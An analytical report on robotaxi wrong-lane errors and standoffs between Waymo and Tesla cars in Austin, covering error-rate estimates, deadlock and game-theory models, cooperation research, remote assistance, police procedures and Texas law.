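Calculating an error rate requires both the number of errors and the number of trips. Herger (2026), in *Waymo’s Uuupsis and Spin*, put Waymo's trips at around four million a month. If its cars made one wrong-lane error per million trips, they would make about four a month, enough for a new video nearly every week if somebody filmed them all.

Herger gives no source for the figure of four million trips a month, and it is probably too high. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week and had provided 15 million in all of 2025, as quoted by Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. By August the New York Times reported about 500,000 a week, or roughly 2.2 million a month. For four million to be right, Waymo's monthly total would have had to nearly double between August and early November. Herger may have mistaken a quarterly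 figure for a monthly one, because California, Waymo's largest market, had 4.08 million rides from July to September. It had 1,528,823 in September alone, according to state Public Utilities Commission data used by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At 2.2 million trips a month, one error per million trips gives about two errors a month.

The number of errors is much harder to find. Counting Dowling's, the cases above include five Waymos in oncoming lanes between December 2025 and November 2026, leaving out the undated one in Arizona. Waymo probably provided about 23 million rides over those twelve months. Five errors in 23 million rides is one in 4.6 million, but this is close to a minimum, since it assumes that every error was filmed and reached the press. The true rate depends on how many went unseen:

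| If the true rate were | Waymo would make, per year | Share that became one of the five known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million trips | 23 errors | about 1 in 5 |
| 1 per 100,000 trips | 230 errors | about 1 in 46 |
| 1 per 10,000 trips | 2,300 errors | about 1 in 460 |

The top two rows are both plausible. An error is reported only if someone records it, recognises the mistake, posts the video and attracts a reporter's attention. Many wide turns last only a moment, and on an empty street at night there may be no one to see them. The bottom row is less plausible because it implies more than six errors a day by cars that passengers and other drivers film constantly, but the videos alone can't exclude it. A steady trickle of clips is therefore consistent with a very low error rate or one at least ten times higher.

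Austin gives a slightly better estimate. Four of the five cases happened there, though Austin has only a small part of Waymo's fleet. In August, Waymo's nearly 4,000 cars made 500,000 trips a week, or about 125 each. If Austin had 250 Waymos, as 快科技 reported, and they were equally busy, they would have made around 1.6 million trips in a year. Four errors in that many trips is a rate of one in 400,000, more than ten times the national minimum. Dowling's case was the reason for looking at Austin, so it is fairer to leave it out, and the rate is then about one in 540,000.

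Waymo's higher apparent error rate in Austin probably owes more to people noticing and reporting more of its mistakes there than to worse driving. Tesla fans film a lot in Austin, and a search that starts from an Austin incident will turn up other Austin incidents. If reporting explains the difference, the national minimum misses most errors, and the real rate everywhere is at least as high as the one found in Austin. These estimates rely on three or four videos and an unconfirmed fleet size, so they could easily be off by a factor of three.

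If Waymos end up in the wrong lane every week in Austin, as claimed, they make 52 such errors a year, or one in about 31,000 trips. About 48 of those 52 would have gone unreported, which is quite possible. It is also quite possible that the errors are so rare that most of them are already on video.

Errors per trip is also an imperfect measure. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter were driven with no rider aboard. A wrong-lane turn by an empty car is just as dangerous to oncoming traffic, but no passenger is there to film it. Errors per mile would be a fairer measure, and errors per turn at a traffic light would be fairer still, since a car that mostly drives straight along main roads has fewer chances to make this mistake.

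### What data would settle it

Regulators already collect some figures on events that don't involve a crash. The California data that Hubbard describes include 201 collisions in the third quarter, counting any contact however minor, and 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote assistance staff helped a car. Neither total counts wrong-lane errors separately. At one error per million trips, California would have had about four that quarter. Even if remote assistance staff had handled them all, the total wouldn't distinguish them from more than 160,000 other stops.

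Waymo and Tesla could produce a much better count from their own recordings. They would need to publish how often their cars entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic, how far and for how long they drove in it, and their total miles in the same city. They would have to count planned detours separately, so that driving around a parked van wasn't recorded as a bad turn. An automatic count would also miss some of the most important errors, because software that misclassified the oncoming lane as an ordinary one during a turn would log the turn as normal. Someone, preferably from outside the company, would have to check a random sample of turns against the video and a correct map.

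A city could get a rougher answer by putting cameras at junctions. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in a given number of attempts, its true rate is very probably below three divided by that number. If Waymos made 200 right turns a day at a junction, cameras would record about 30,000 in five months. If none ended in the wrong lane, the rate there would very probably be below one in 10,000 turns. Showing that it was below one in a million would take three million turns with none in the wrong lane, which would take about 41 years at that junction or five months across 100 like it.

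The same cameras could count Teslas, which would allow a comparison of the two companies on the same streets. There currently isn't even a rough rate for Tesla to compare with Waymo's.

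## Why robotaxis get stuck facing each other

A wrong-lane turn could explain how a Waymo came to face a Cybercab in Austin, but not why the cars stayed there. When two human drivers meet like this, the one who made the mistake usually backs up and tries again.

### What makes it a standoff

Cars are in a standoff when they are waiting for each other in a circle. A queue at a red light is different because the car at the front is waiting only for the light, so the queue clears when the light changes. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding deadlocks in driving software, defines a deadlock by drawing an arrow from each car to any car it is waiting for. If the arrows lead from a car back to itself, the cars on that loop are deadlocked.

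In Austin, the Cybercab and the Waymo in front of it were each waiting for the other to move. The rear Waymo was waiting for the Cybercab, but the Cybercab needed the rear Waymo to move only if it had to reverse. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026), which deals with driverless vehicles in narrow industrial lanes, calls this a nested deadlock, in which a vehicle gives way to others that are already stuck. Removing the rear Waymo wouldn't have stopped the other two cars from waiting for each other, but it would have given the Cybercab room to back out.

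Dowling's photos show where the cars stood but not what they were waiting for. The Waymo in front may have been waiting for its remote staff rather than for the Cybercab. The reason a car has stopped is hard to determine even in a simulator that records everything. Cheng and colleagues' program reported a deadlock when cars had stood still for five seconds and their predicted paths conflicted. When people reviewed the recordings, they confirmed 68% of the reports for one driving system and 40% for another.

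Computer scientists have known since 1971 that a deadlock needs four conditions, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) applies them to warehouse robots. On a road, the conditions are that two cars cannot occupy the same space, each car keeps its space while it waits for more, nobody takes a car's space away, and the cars wait for each other in a circle. Removing any one condition ends the deadlock. Reversing a car removes the second because the car gives up its space, and towing it removes the third because the space is taken from it.

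### The moves open to the three cars

To get around the Waymo, the Cybercab would have had to cross the centre line into the lane the Waymo should have used. That lane carries cars coming away from the traffic light, so its software could reasonably have rejected the move even if there was room. If there wasn't, the Cybercab was trapped until one of the Waymos moved.

The shortest solution was for the Waymo in front to reverse towards the junction and then drive into its proper lane, without any other car having to move. But according to Dowling, the Waymo had just come from a traffic light, so it would have been reversing towards turning cars and possibly pedestrians. Another car could also have pulled up behind it.

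It might instead have steered into its proper lane, which was on its right. In Inglewood, the Waymo that ABC7 Los Angeles reported on got out of the wrong lane this way, though it had more space. A car the size of an I-PACE needs very roughly a metre and a half of clear road ahead to steer out from behind an obstacle as wide as itself. If the Austin Waymo was closer than that to the Cybercab, it would have had to reverse a little first. It would also have needed a gap in the other lane, and its software would have had to detect that it was on the wrong side. Software that had mistaken the oncoming lane for its own would treat the correct move as a swerve into oncoming traffic.

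The remaining option required all three cars to move in the right order. The rear Waymo would back up, the Cybercab would back up into the space, and the front Waymo would then change lanes. This plan was most likely to fail at the rear Waymo, which was behind a stopped car, apparently on the approach to a traffic light, where a car would normally wait. Traffic behind it could also have made backing up impossible. And if the front Waymo had then driven forward in the same lane instead of changing lanes, the standoff would have continued a few metres down the street.

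Waymos can reverse. In November 2026, Herger posted a video of one that had backed up too far and got into difficulty, which illustrates why software might avoid reversing. Zhang, Guang and colleagues (2024), in *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles*, call the general difficulty the "freezing robot problem". When the surroundings are complicated enough, the software rates every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or shuffles back and forth. Each rejection may be reasonable by itself. But if the software compares the risk of moving now with the drawback of waiting one more second, it will nearly always choose to wait, and it can keep making that choice for a very long time.

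### A game for two cars

Even when reversing is safe, each car may do better if the other one does it. A simple game shows how this can keep both in place. Suppose two cars are nose to nose, each with free space behind it. If either backs up, both can continue their journeys, which is worth 10 to each. Backing up costs the car that does it an amount *c*, which is more than 0 and less than 10 and stands for the delay and the risk. The cars choose at the same time and can't communicate. Each car's result is then:

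| | The other car backs up | The other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **This car backs up** | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |
| **This car waits** | 10 | 0 |

Each car does better to wait if the other backs up, and to back up if the other waits. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in each of which exactly one car reverses, but nothing in it determines which car should reverse.

Two identical cars with no way to tell their roles apart have to follow the same strategy. If that strategy is always to wait, they stay stuck, and if it is always to back up, both pay the cost when one would have been enough. The only stable strategy they can share is a random one. Let *p* be the probability that a car backs up. A car that waits gets 10 if the other backs up and nothing otherwise, so on average it gets 10*p*. A car that backs up gets 10 − *c* whatever the other does. If one of these amounts were larger,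 the car would always choose that option, so a random choice is stable only if they are equal:

10*p* = 10 − *c*, which gives *p* = 1 − *c*/10.

Each car then waits with probability *c*/10, and the probability that both wait is (*c*/10)². Neither car moves in 4% of cases when the penalty for backing up is small (*c* = 2), and this rises to 81% when the penalty is large (*c* = 9).

With *c* = 2, both cars back up 64% of the time, and exactly one does only 32% of the time. With *c* = 9, exactly one backs up 18% of the time. Each car gets 10 − *c* on average, the same as if it always backed up, so neither gains anything from the chance that the other will do it. If something had assigned the job to one car, the two together would have gotten *c* more.

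This game illustrates the problem but does not describe the companies' software. Real cars can also try again. If the cars with *c* = 9 chose again every ten seconds with the same odds, at least one would move after about five attempts on average, or a little under a minute. But a car that can try again has more reason to wait for the other to move, so the standoff could last longer.

Researchers have used similar games to model moving traffic. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes an influential model that treats two cars approaching a junction without signals as players in a game of chicken. Each can go or yield, and they may collide if both go. In a standoff, the cars have already avoided the collision, and the remaining question is which one has to back up.

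The game fits Austin less well, because the Cybercab had a car behind it. The Waymo in front had nothing to gain by waiting for the Cybercab to reverse, so it should have backed up as long as *c* was below 10. If it was able to reverse but stayed put, there are two likely explanations within the game. Its software may have rated reversing towards the junction as worse than staying stuck, or it may not have accounted for the Cybercab being boxed in. A message from the Cybercab could have corrected only the second problem.

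### Standoffs and jams elsewhere

The October 2026 encounter in Austin is closer to the game. According to 快科技, a Waymo I-PACE and a Zoox came face to face on a street with parked cars on both sides, and a Cybercab was also involved. The person who filmed them said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, but repeated moves back and forth didn't clear the blockage. In the terminology of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling*, this would be a livelock, meaning continuous activity without progress.

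Adding a third car to the game makes it slightly more likely that nobody moves. If one car backing up is still enough to free everyone, waiting fails only when both of the others wait too. The chance that nobody moves becomes (*c*/10) to the power of 1.5, which is about 9% for *c* = 2 and 85% for *c* = 9. But in October one car reportedly reversed, and it didn't help. On a street full of parked cars, backing up works only if the car reaches a gap and stays there while the others pass. The Zoox may have been the best car to do this, since it can drive equally well in either direction. Neither 快科技 nor Herger, who posted the video, describes it backing out or explains how the standoff ended.

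The San Francisco standoff, by contrast, involved three Waymos. Weedston (2025), in *Not the Waymo standoff*, reported on 10 December that a resident had posted a video of it the previous Sunday. The video shows a steep, narrow residential street where two of the cars appear to have touched and the third, coming the other way, stopped several feet from them. The cars seemed to be empty, according to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*, and residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

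A Waymo worker eventually cleared the street. InsideEVs wrote that a technician got into one of the cars and moved it. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reported instead that the worker opened the driver's door and the car then backed up by itself, which let another car drive uphill. If IBTimes UK is right, the car was able to make the move that ended the jam but didn't until a person arrived.

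This case may not show that the cars failed to negotiate. InsideEVs explained that a Waymo comes to a controlled stop when it detects abnormal force, and remote staff then review the situation. If the cars had touched, two of them may have stopped because of a suspected collision, and the third because the road was blocked. All three would then have been waiting for Waymo's staff rather than for each other.

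A better example of Waymos blocking one another comes from November 2024. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video in which two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. At each end, one Waymo was waiting behind another, much like the rear Waymo in Austin. Banafa, an expert, told the outlet that each car "acts independently to stay safe", which can cause confusion when the cars are close together.

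Herger described 23 Waymos stuck behind a parked van in San Francisco. They were in a queue rather than a standoff, because the van wasn't waiting for any of them. The rule against crossing a solid line stopped the first Waymo and so held up every one behind it.

A Tesla robotaxi in Austin made the opposite mistake in August 2026. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes a Model Y that tried to turn right at a large junction and drove into a corner closed off by bollards to protect pedestrians. It sat there for several seconds, then freed itself by driving between two bollards and hitting them instead of reversing. Street images show that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024. A company that penalised waiting heavily enough to prevent every standoff would risk more collisions like this one.

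*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has already made its cars less timid, and that they were making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard when lights turned green. Assertive driving can help a car get through a gap before another arrives. It helps less once two cars are nose to nose, because the assertive choice is then to keep waiting or edge forward, as the Waymo did in October.

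### What radio messages could add

In vehicle-to-vehicle communication, cars send each other direct radio messages. The most basic kind is a short broadcast of a car's position, speed and direction, typically repeated about ten times a second. It is useful at a blind corner, where a car's own sensors can't detect what is coming. In Austin it would have given the two cars facing each other little new information, since each could already detect a stationary car in front of it. But it could have alerted the Waymo in front to another car directly behind the Cybercab.

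SAE International, whose scale of automation Texas uses, also has a standard for cooperation between vehicles. It distinguishes four classes of cooperation, in which cars share their status, share their intentions, seek an agreement with each other, or follow instructions, for example from a road authority. Resolving a standoff would mostly require sharing intentions and seeking an agreement. A Cybercab might send a message that it can't reverse, and a Waymo might reply that it is about to. A common standard lets cars from different companies understand such messages, but it doesn't require either car to back up. Companies would also have to guard against false messages, because otherwise someone with a radio could make robotaxis reverse.

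*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrates a system in which cars agree on their movements before they meet. "Day 3" is the stage at which cars coordinate their movements as well as exchange information. Each miniature car sends a controller its planned path and speeds through a junction. The controller checks this plan against those it has already accepted, looking for conflicts before, within and after the junction. If it finds one, it asks the car to enter later, and the two repeat the exchange until they agree.

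A controller like this could prevent two cars from claiming the same lane at the same time, but it would have had more trouble with Dowling's Waymo. If the car's plan was to turn into its proper lane and it swung wide, the controller would have approved a plan that the car then failed to follow. If the software had misidentified the lane, the plan would have been wrong, though the controller could have caught the error by checking the plan against its own map.

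Other researchers let cars negotiate in ordinary language. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), language models in each car write messages about who should go first, and the system converts the conversation into a speed instruction for each car. In one test in *CoopReflect* (2025), a car needs to use the opposite lane to pass a stopped truck, and a car already in that lane can reply and change its plans. This is similar to the November 2024 jam around the Amazon van. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) argues for such messages in general. They would be useful in a standoff because engineers don't have to anticipate every awkward position and define a code for it.

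Conversation doesn't guarantee agreement, though. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had language models bargain over how much of a road automated and human-driven vehicles should get. In one example, both sides were told to be fair, and their claims added up to 110% of the road in the first round, 105% in the second and 100% in the third. In another, two aggressive negotiators kept adjusting their claims and giving reasons, but the total never became feasible. The system then imposed a fallback division based on how many vehicles of each kind there were. Deciding which of two cars should reverse is a different problem, but it probably needs a fallback too.

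Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that radio is not a complete remedy. In the CARLA simulator, they tested Roach, a learned driving system without communication between cars, and OpenCDA, which has rules for cars that exchange messages. The tests used a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Their program searched for deadlocks by changing the cars' routes and starting times to make them reach the same spot together. It ran five times on each layout, for two hours each time. The averages for the four layouts add up to 65.4 reported deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA. After people reviewed the recordings, the totals were almost equal, at 46.4 and 48.2.

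The difference was larger when the program generated traffic at random instead of seeking out conflicts. Reviewers confirmed 5.4 deadlocks in total for Roach and 21.8 for OpenCDA. In one case on the motorway, a car slowed to join a group while the group's lead car slowed to avoid it, and both stopped. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation are sensitive to the order in which the cars make decisions.

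The counts show that cars can exchange messages and still end up waiting for each other. The experiment can't show that communication makes deadlocks more likely, because Roach and OpenCDA differ in much more than their use of messages. A fair test would run the same system with its radio on and off. The counts also don't measure how often real robotaxis get stuck.

快科技 was right that cars from different companies lack a way to negotiate with each other, and a good one would help in some standoffs. In the game, it could assign the reversing to one car, which would remove the 81% chance of a jam even when backing up is heavily penalized. It wouldn't help if both cars rated reversing as worse than staying put. A shared operator doesn't guarantee coordination either, as the four Waymos around the Amazon van showed. Waymo can contact all of its cars, but their software may not have used that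 connection to agree on who should go first.

### Doing without radio

Human drivers get by without radio partly because they share conventions. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a car park with an entrance too narrow for two cars. Cars leaving might have priority, with the two directions alternating if queues form on both sides. Drivers shouldn't be able to save time by breaking the convention, or impatient ones will ignore it. The thesis argues for a stricter standard, called subgame-perfect equilibrium, under which following the convention remains in everyone's interest even after somebody has broken it. On Dowling's account, the Austin standoff started with a broken rule, so a useful convention would have to cover what cars should do after a rule is broken.

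The obvious convention is that the car on the wrong side of the road has to back up. In Austin, this rule would have made the correct car reverse, but only if that car's software had detected that it was on the wrong side. Otherwise, each car would treat the other as the one on the wrong side and wait for it to move.

A fixed order of priority can also fail if the car that is supposed to act can't. In an experiment with two robot arms, *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) tested a rule under which one arm always yielded to the other. The rule succeeded in only 11 of 20 trials. If something delayed the leading arm, the follower kept waiting even though the leader couldn't move. A rule requiring the Cybercab to reverse would have failed in Austin for a similar reason, because the car was caught between two Waymos and couldn't back up.

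Robots can also avoid some standoffs by adjusting their speed early. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), each robot checks how directly it and another robot are heading towards each other. If the angle is small enough, it changes its speed slightly so that one arrives first, without the two exchanging messages. This only works while the robots are still moving, because stationary robots have no speed to adjust. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) notes that a symmetrical layout can deadlock robots that only react to their surroundings, even if their controllers have different settings. Differences between Waymo's and Tesla's software therefore don't guarantee that one car will give way.

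On narrow roads, a car may need to plan further ahead. *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) simulated cars that coordinated without radio where the road narrowed, by weighing the comfort and safety of both vehicles' paths. Zhang and colleagues' more recent method looks for gaps between parked vehicles where two cars can pass. It picks a gap based on the cars' positions and speeds, then compares ways of entering it, including backing in. In their simulations, this got cars through narrow streets at a high rate. The method might have helped in October, when the Cybercab apparently backed up without reaching a useful gap. It is less suited to Dowling's case because their formulation of the problem includes parked and oncoming vehicles but not a car close behind.

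Software can also learn to clear a jam in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with copies of the same software controlling all the traffic. Each car could observe the others' positions and speeds but not their destinations. Without exchanging messages or being given a special rule for standoffs, the cars learned to resolve occasional gridlocks and to make multi-point turns when an accident blocked the road.

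The system did worse in traffic controlled by different software. In tests in the CARLA simulator, gridlocks caused by the simulator's own cars accounted for 33% of all recorded infractions. Skills that work between copies of one system may not work with another company's cars.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found something similar when they trained much smaller systems on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In the CARLA simulator, some of their cars got stuck after pulling out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time to avoid a crash, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to Dowling's standoff, although the simulated car was overtaking rather than turning.

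Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, where the side-road car should yield. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the meetings. Hiding the stop lines from the software changed the result in only one meeting. The cars had learned to let each other through without learning the traffic rule that human drivers follow. Two companies that trained their cars separately could end up with different habits that work well within each fleet but not between them.

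A random delay might be a simpler solution for cars that are already stuck. Suppose that every robotaxi with free space behind it waited a random time of up to 30 seconds and then backed up, unless the other car had already started to. If a car needs two seconds to detect that the other is reversing, both would back up at once in about 13% of standoffs. They could then stop and pick new random times, and the chance of failing twice in a row would be under 2%. Both companies would have to adopt the rule, but the cars would not need to communicate by radio or agree about who was at fault.

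In Austin, the Cybercab would have had no free space, so it would not have taken part. The Waymo in front would have backed up within 30 seconds if the road behind it was clear and its software classified reversing near a junction as safe. If another car had already stopped behind that Waymo, a rule covering only the two facing cars would not have been enough, and somebody would have had to clear the queue first.

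## Who gets a stuck robotaxi moving, and who answers for it

A stuck robotaxi keeps looking for a path. It may find one when a nearby car moves, or when its software accepts a manoeuvre it had been rejecting. If neither happens, somebody has to help, usually one of the company's remote staff.

### Remote staff

When a Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker, who sees live video from the car's exterior cameras. The worker can answer the question, choose a lane or propose a path, but can't steer the car. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February that the staff "provide guidance" and the car remains in charge of the driving (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*).

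The useful advice for the Waymo facing Dowling would have been to reverse a little and move to the right, though the car could still have rejected it.

Some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, and Peña couldn't tell the senators how many were abroad. Senator Ed Markey objected that the staff could receive outdated information, that the link could be hacked and that the staff might not have US driving licences. Waymo replied that it checks their driving and criminal records and requires all of them to hold a car or van licence, but it didn't specify from which country. Delayed video matters less in a standoff than in moving traffic because the cars are stationary.

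Waymo's 70 or so workers on duty are probably enough on an ordinary day, and the two Waymos in Austin would not have strained them. Hubbard's figure of 161,824 remotely assisted stops in California from July to September is about 73 an hour, or roughly one per worker. Staff are more likely to fall behind when many cars get stuck at once. A power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymos, or about 23 for each of 70 workers, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

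Tesla's remote staff can do more. According to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, Steakley wrote to Markey for Tesla that an operator can take temporary control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and, once the car's software grants access, drive it at up to 10 mph. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, gave a different impression at the February hearing. He told senators that Tesla uses remote operators too, but that nobody outside the car can access the layer of the system that controls going, stopping and steering.

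The two statements are compatible if Moravy meant that an intruder couldn't seize the controls. Still, anyone who heard only his testimony could reasonably have concluded that Tesla's staff never steer the cars. Steakley described remote driving. According to the letter, its purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or first responder. The operators are Tesla employees in Austin and Palo Alto, California.

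Remote driving has its own risks. In a crash report that Walford described in July, a remote operator took over a Model Y that had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. It was the first report in which Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver, though two earlier incidents had occurred during remote interventions, in July 2025 and January 2026. Three incidents can't show how risky the practice is without a count of the interventions that went well. But a standoff calls for the kind of slow repositioning in a tight spot that the operator attempted in Houston.

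Tesla can probably drive a Cybercab remotely as well. Gizmodo, summarising the manual for emergency crews, wrote that Tesla will mostly move the car for them remotely. But the passage from Tesla's plan for the car quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* offers an officer only "guidance or assistance" with moving it by its on-board controls. Dowling's Cybercab was stationary, so it met the speed condition in Steakley's letter. But a remote operator could have helped only if there was room to drive around the Waymo in front.

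### What a passenger can do

If a Cybercab passenger calls support, Tesla's staff can talk to them through the car's speakers and may look through the cabin camera. The Pull Over button is of little use in a standoff because the blocked car can't reach the side of the road.

Getting out may make things worse, because unbuckling or leaving a door open makes the Cybercab park. On the Model Y robotaxi, once self-driving mode is off, it stays off until a Tesla employee reviews the incident and turns it back on, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026). If the Cybercab works the same way, a passenger who gets out leaves the car unable to free itself until Tesla's staff respond. Tesla tells Cybercab passengers to keep their seat belts fastened for the whole trip, even when the car isn't moving, so a passenger following the instructions would stay seated and call support.

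Waymo's passengers can also call support or ask the car to pull over. The I-PACE has a steering wheel, but Waymo doesn't let passengers use it.

### Police and field staff

Texas requires every company that runs driverless cars commercially to give the state a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach the company's support staff, how to get a car off the road and tow it, and how to tell whether the car is driving itself. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans from Waymo and Tesla.

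Under the plan, an officer asks Tesla to remotely move a Model Y robotaxi that is blocking a road. If Tesla can't, the officer can request access to the controls by holding a badge up to a camera on the pillar behind the front door. Towing is the last resort. An officer can also ask Tesla to keep its robotaxis about 1,000 feet away from a place, for roughly an hour by default. That would keep more Tesla robotaxis from joining a traffic jam, but it wouldn't keep Waymos away.

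For a Cybercab, the same badge check lets Tesla unlock the on-screen joystick that two riders had found but couldn't use. EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026) reported that one of those riders got into a car whose screen still showed a charging station. He took this as a sign that an employee had last used the joystick to park the car there, so Tesla's staff may use the joystick routinely.

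Officers can also push a Cybercab a very short distance, again with Tesla's help. The car must have power and be in neutral, and the parking brake comes on if it rolls faster than 5 mph. A tow crew must lift all four wheels off the ground, because the motor can overheat if the wheels spin. The tow strap is behind the front licence plate, and the front of Dowling's car was facing a Waymo, so a tow truck would probably have had trouble reaching the strap until the Waymo moved.

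An officer in Austin would have done better to start with the Waymo in front, which has ordinary controls. Austin police had already driven a Waymo out of the way in March 2026, when one going to pick up a passenger blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. Axios reported that an officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system. The Texas Tribune wrote that the officer then drove the car into a nearby parking garage, within a minute and a half of arriving.

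A minute and a half is probably close to the fastest that police can clear a robotaxi, because officers were already rushing to the area, the emergency services had trained for such cases and Waymo's staff answered. Even so, the ambulance driver had to look for another route. The minute and a half also doesn't include the time the Waymo had been in the way before the officer came.

The slowest known case, the 50-minute wait behind two Waymos, is much less well documented. In a video posted on 20 May, the driver, who goes by Emily, said the traffic light had changed about ten times while she waited. Wilson (2026) told her story in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* without naming the city. Emily rang 911, and the dispatcher said someone had already called and an officer was on the way. The video doesn't show one arriving. Eventually one of the Waymos backed up, and a woman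 from the car behind guided Emily through the gap.

Ten changes in 50 minutes would be one every five minutes, which is very slow for a traffic light. Either she missed some or the wait felt longer than it was. If the light changed every two minutes, ten changes would have taken 20 minutes, still a long time for two cars to sit through green lights. Waymo's remote staff could presumably have seen both cars, so either they didn't know about the problem or they couldn't fix it. Waymo had not responded to Wilson when the article came out. Emily got free before any known police arrival, but the Waymos may have stayed longer.

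In Dowling's standoff, police would have had to contact two companies, because neither company's staff can move the other's cars. Moving only the front Waymo would have freed the Cybercab.

### Who counts as the driver in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a 2025 law, makes an automated driving system the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, including for deciding whether the vehicle broke a traffic law. Any ticket goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation to run the car, or to the owner if no authorisation is needed, as with a privately owned car.

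The passenger is not liable for the car's driving, and neither is a remote assistance worker whose bad advice the car follows. California took longer to set up anything comparable. Wilson reported that police there could stop a Waymo for a moving violation but couldn't write a ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. A law due to take effect in the summer of 2026 lets them send the manufacturer a notice instead, and the manufacturer must report it to the state within 72 hours.

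The Texas law is less clear about remote driving. It defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle, so a remote Tesla operator in Palo Alto doesn't qualify. If the automated driving system is no longer engaged when that person takes control, the rule that makes the system the legal operator doesn't apply either. A court would probably treat the person steering as the driver under general traffic law, but the 2025 law doesn't address this. The question could come up if a remote Tesla operator causes a costly crash in Texas.

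### What the state requires and what Austin may do

The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not need an authorisation until 28 May 2026. Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared on the state's list that day, according to EVMagz (2026), and Waymo was registered too. On 2 June, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles announced that the public could now report serious safety concerns online (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). The authorisation requirement and the online reporting system were both in place when Dowling took his ride.

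To get an authorisation, a company must state in writing that its cars carry a recording device, comply with federal law, are registered and insured, and can obey traffic law. It must also certify that the state has the company's plan for emergency crews. The department has to approve any complete application. There is no driving test and no fee, and the authorisation doesn't expire. Running a commercial service without one is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

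The company must also state that its cars can reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system fails. The law defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't require the car to be out of the way, so a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane could satisfy it while causing the kind of blockage that city officials complain about.

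TxDMV can immediately suspend or revoke an authorisation if the company doesn't update its documents or supply them on request. It can also suspend an authorisation or restrict how a car operates on safety grounds, but only if the car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Before acting on safety grounds, the department must give the company time to fix the problem and certify the correction. If the company doesn't do so and the department acts, the company can ask for a review and then a hearing. The hearing must take place within 60 days of the department's final determination, or the company automatically gets its authorisation back. The department has warned that it is unlikely to act on complaints that don't meet the serious-injury standard.

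Austin has much less power. Texas barred cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, and the 2025 law still forbids them to regulate how the cars operate. The city can't limit the number of robotaxis, keep them off a street at school time or require them to clear a jam within five minutes. But police in Austin can enforce state traffic law against a robotaxi as they would against any other vehicle.

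The city can also keep records, train its crews and talk to the companies. By early March 2026 it had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023. Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026) reported that by September the city had ten entries about Tesla's cars, including one about a car that drove the wrong way on a street temporarily made one-way, and that Tesla trained Austin's emergency crews before the Cybercab's launch. Such cooperation helps after a car gets stuck, but it depends on the companies' goodwill.

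### What fines have achieved

Austin can fine Waymo for parking illegally and has done so 83 times since 2024. The fines came to $9,325, and Waymo had paid most of them by July 2026, according to *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026). Sixty-four of the tickets were for parking in tow-away zones. One car got a $519 fine for stopping in a disabled space.

Popa argues that so many tickets of one kind point to a fault in the software rather than isolated errors. That is plausible, since every car runs much the same software, but another explanation may be that wardens patrol tow-away zones more often than other kerbs. The fines average about $112, and Austin issued roughly one every week or two, which a company with thousands of cars can treat as a small running cost.

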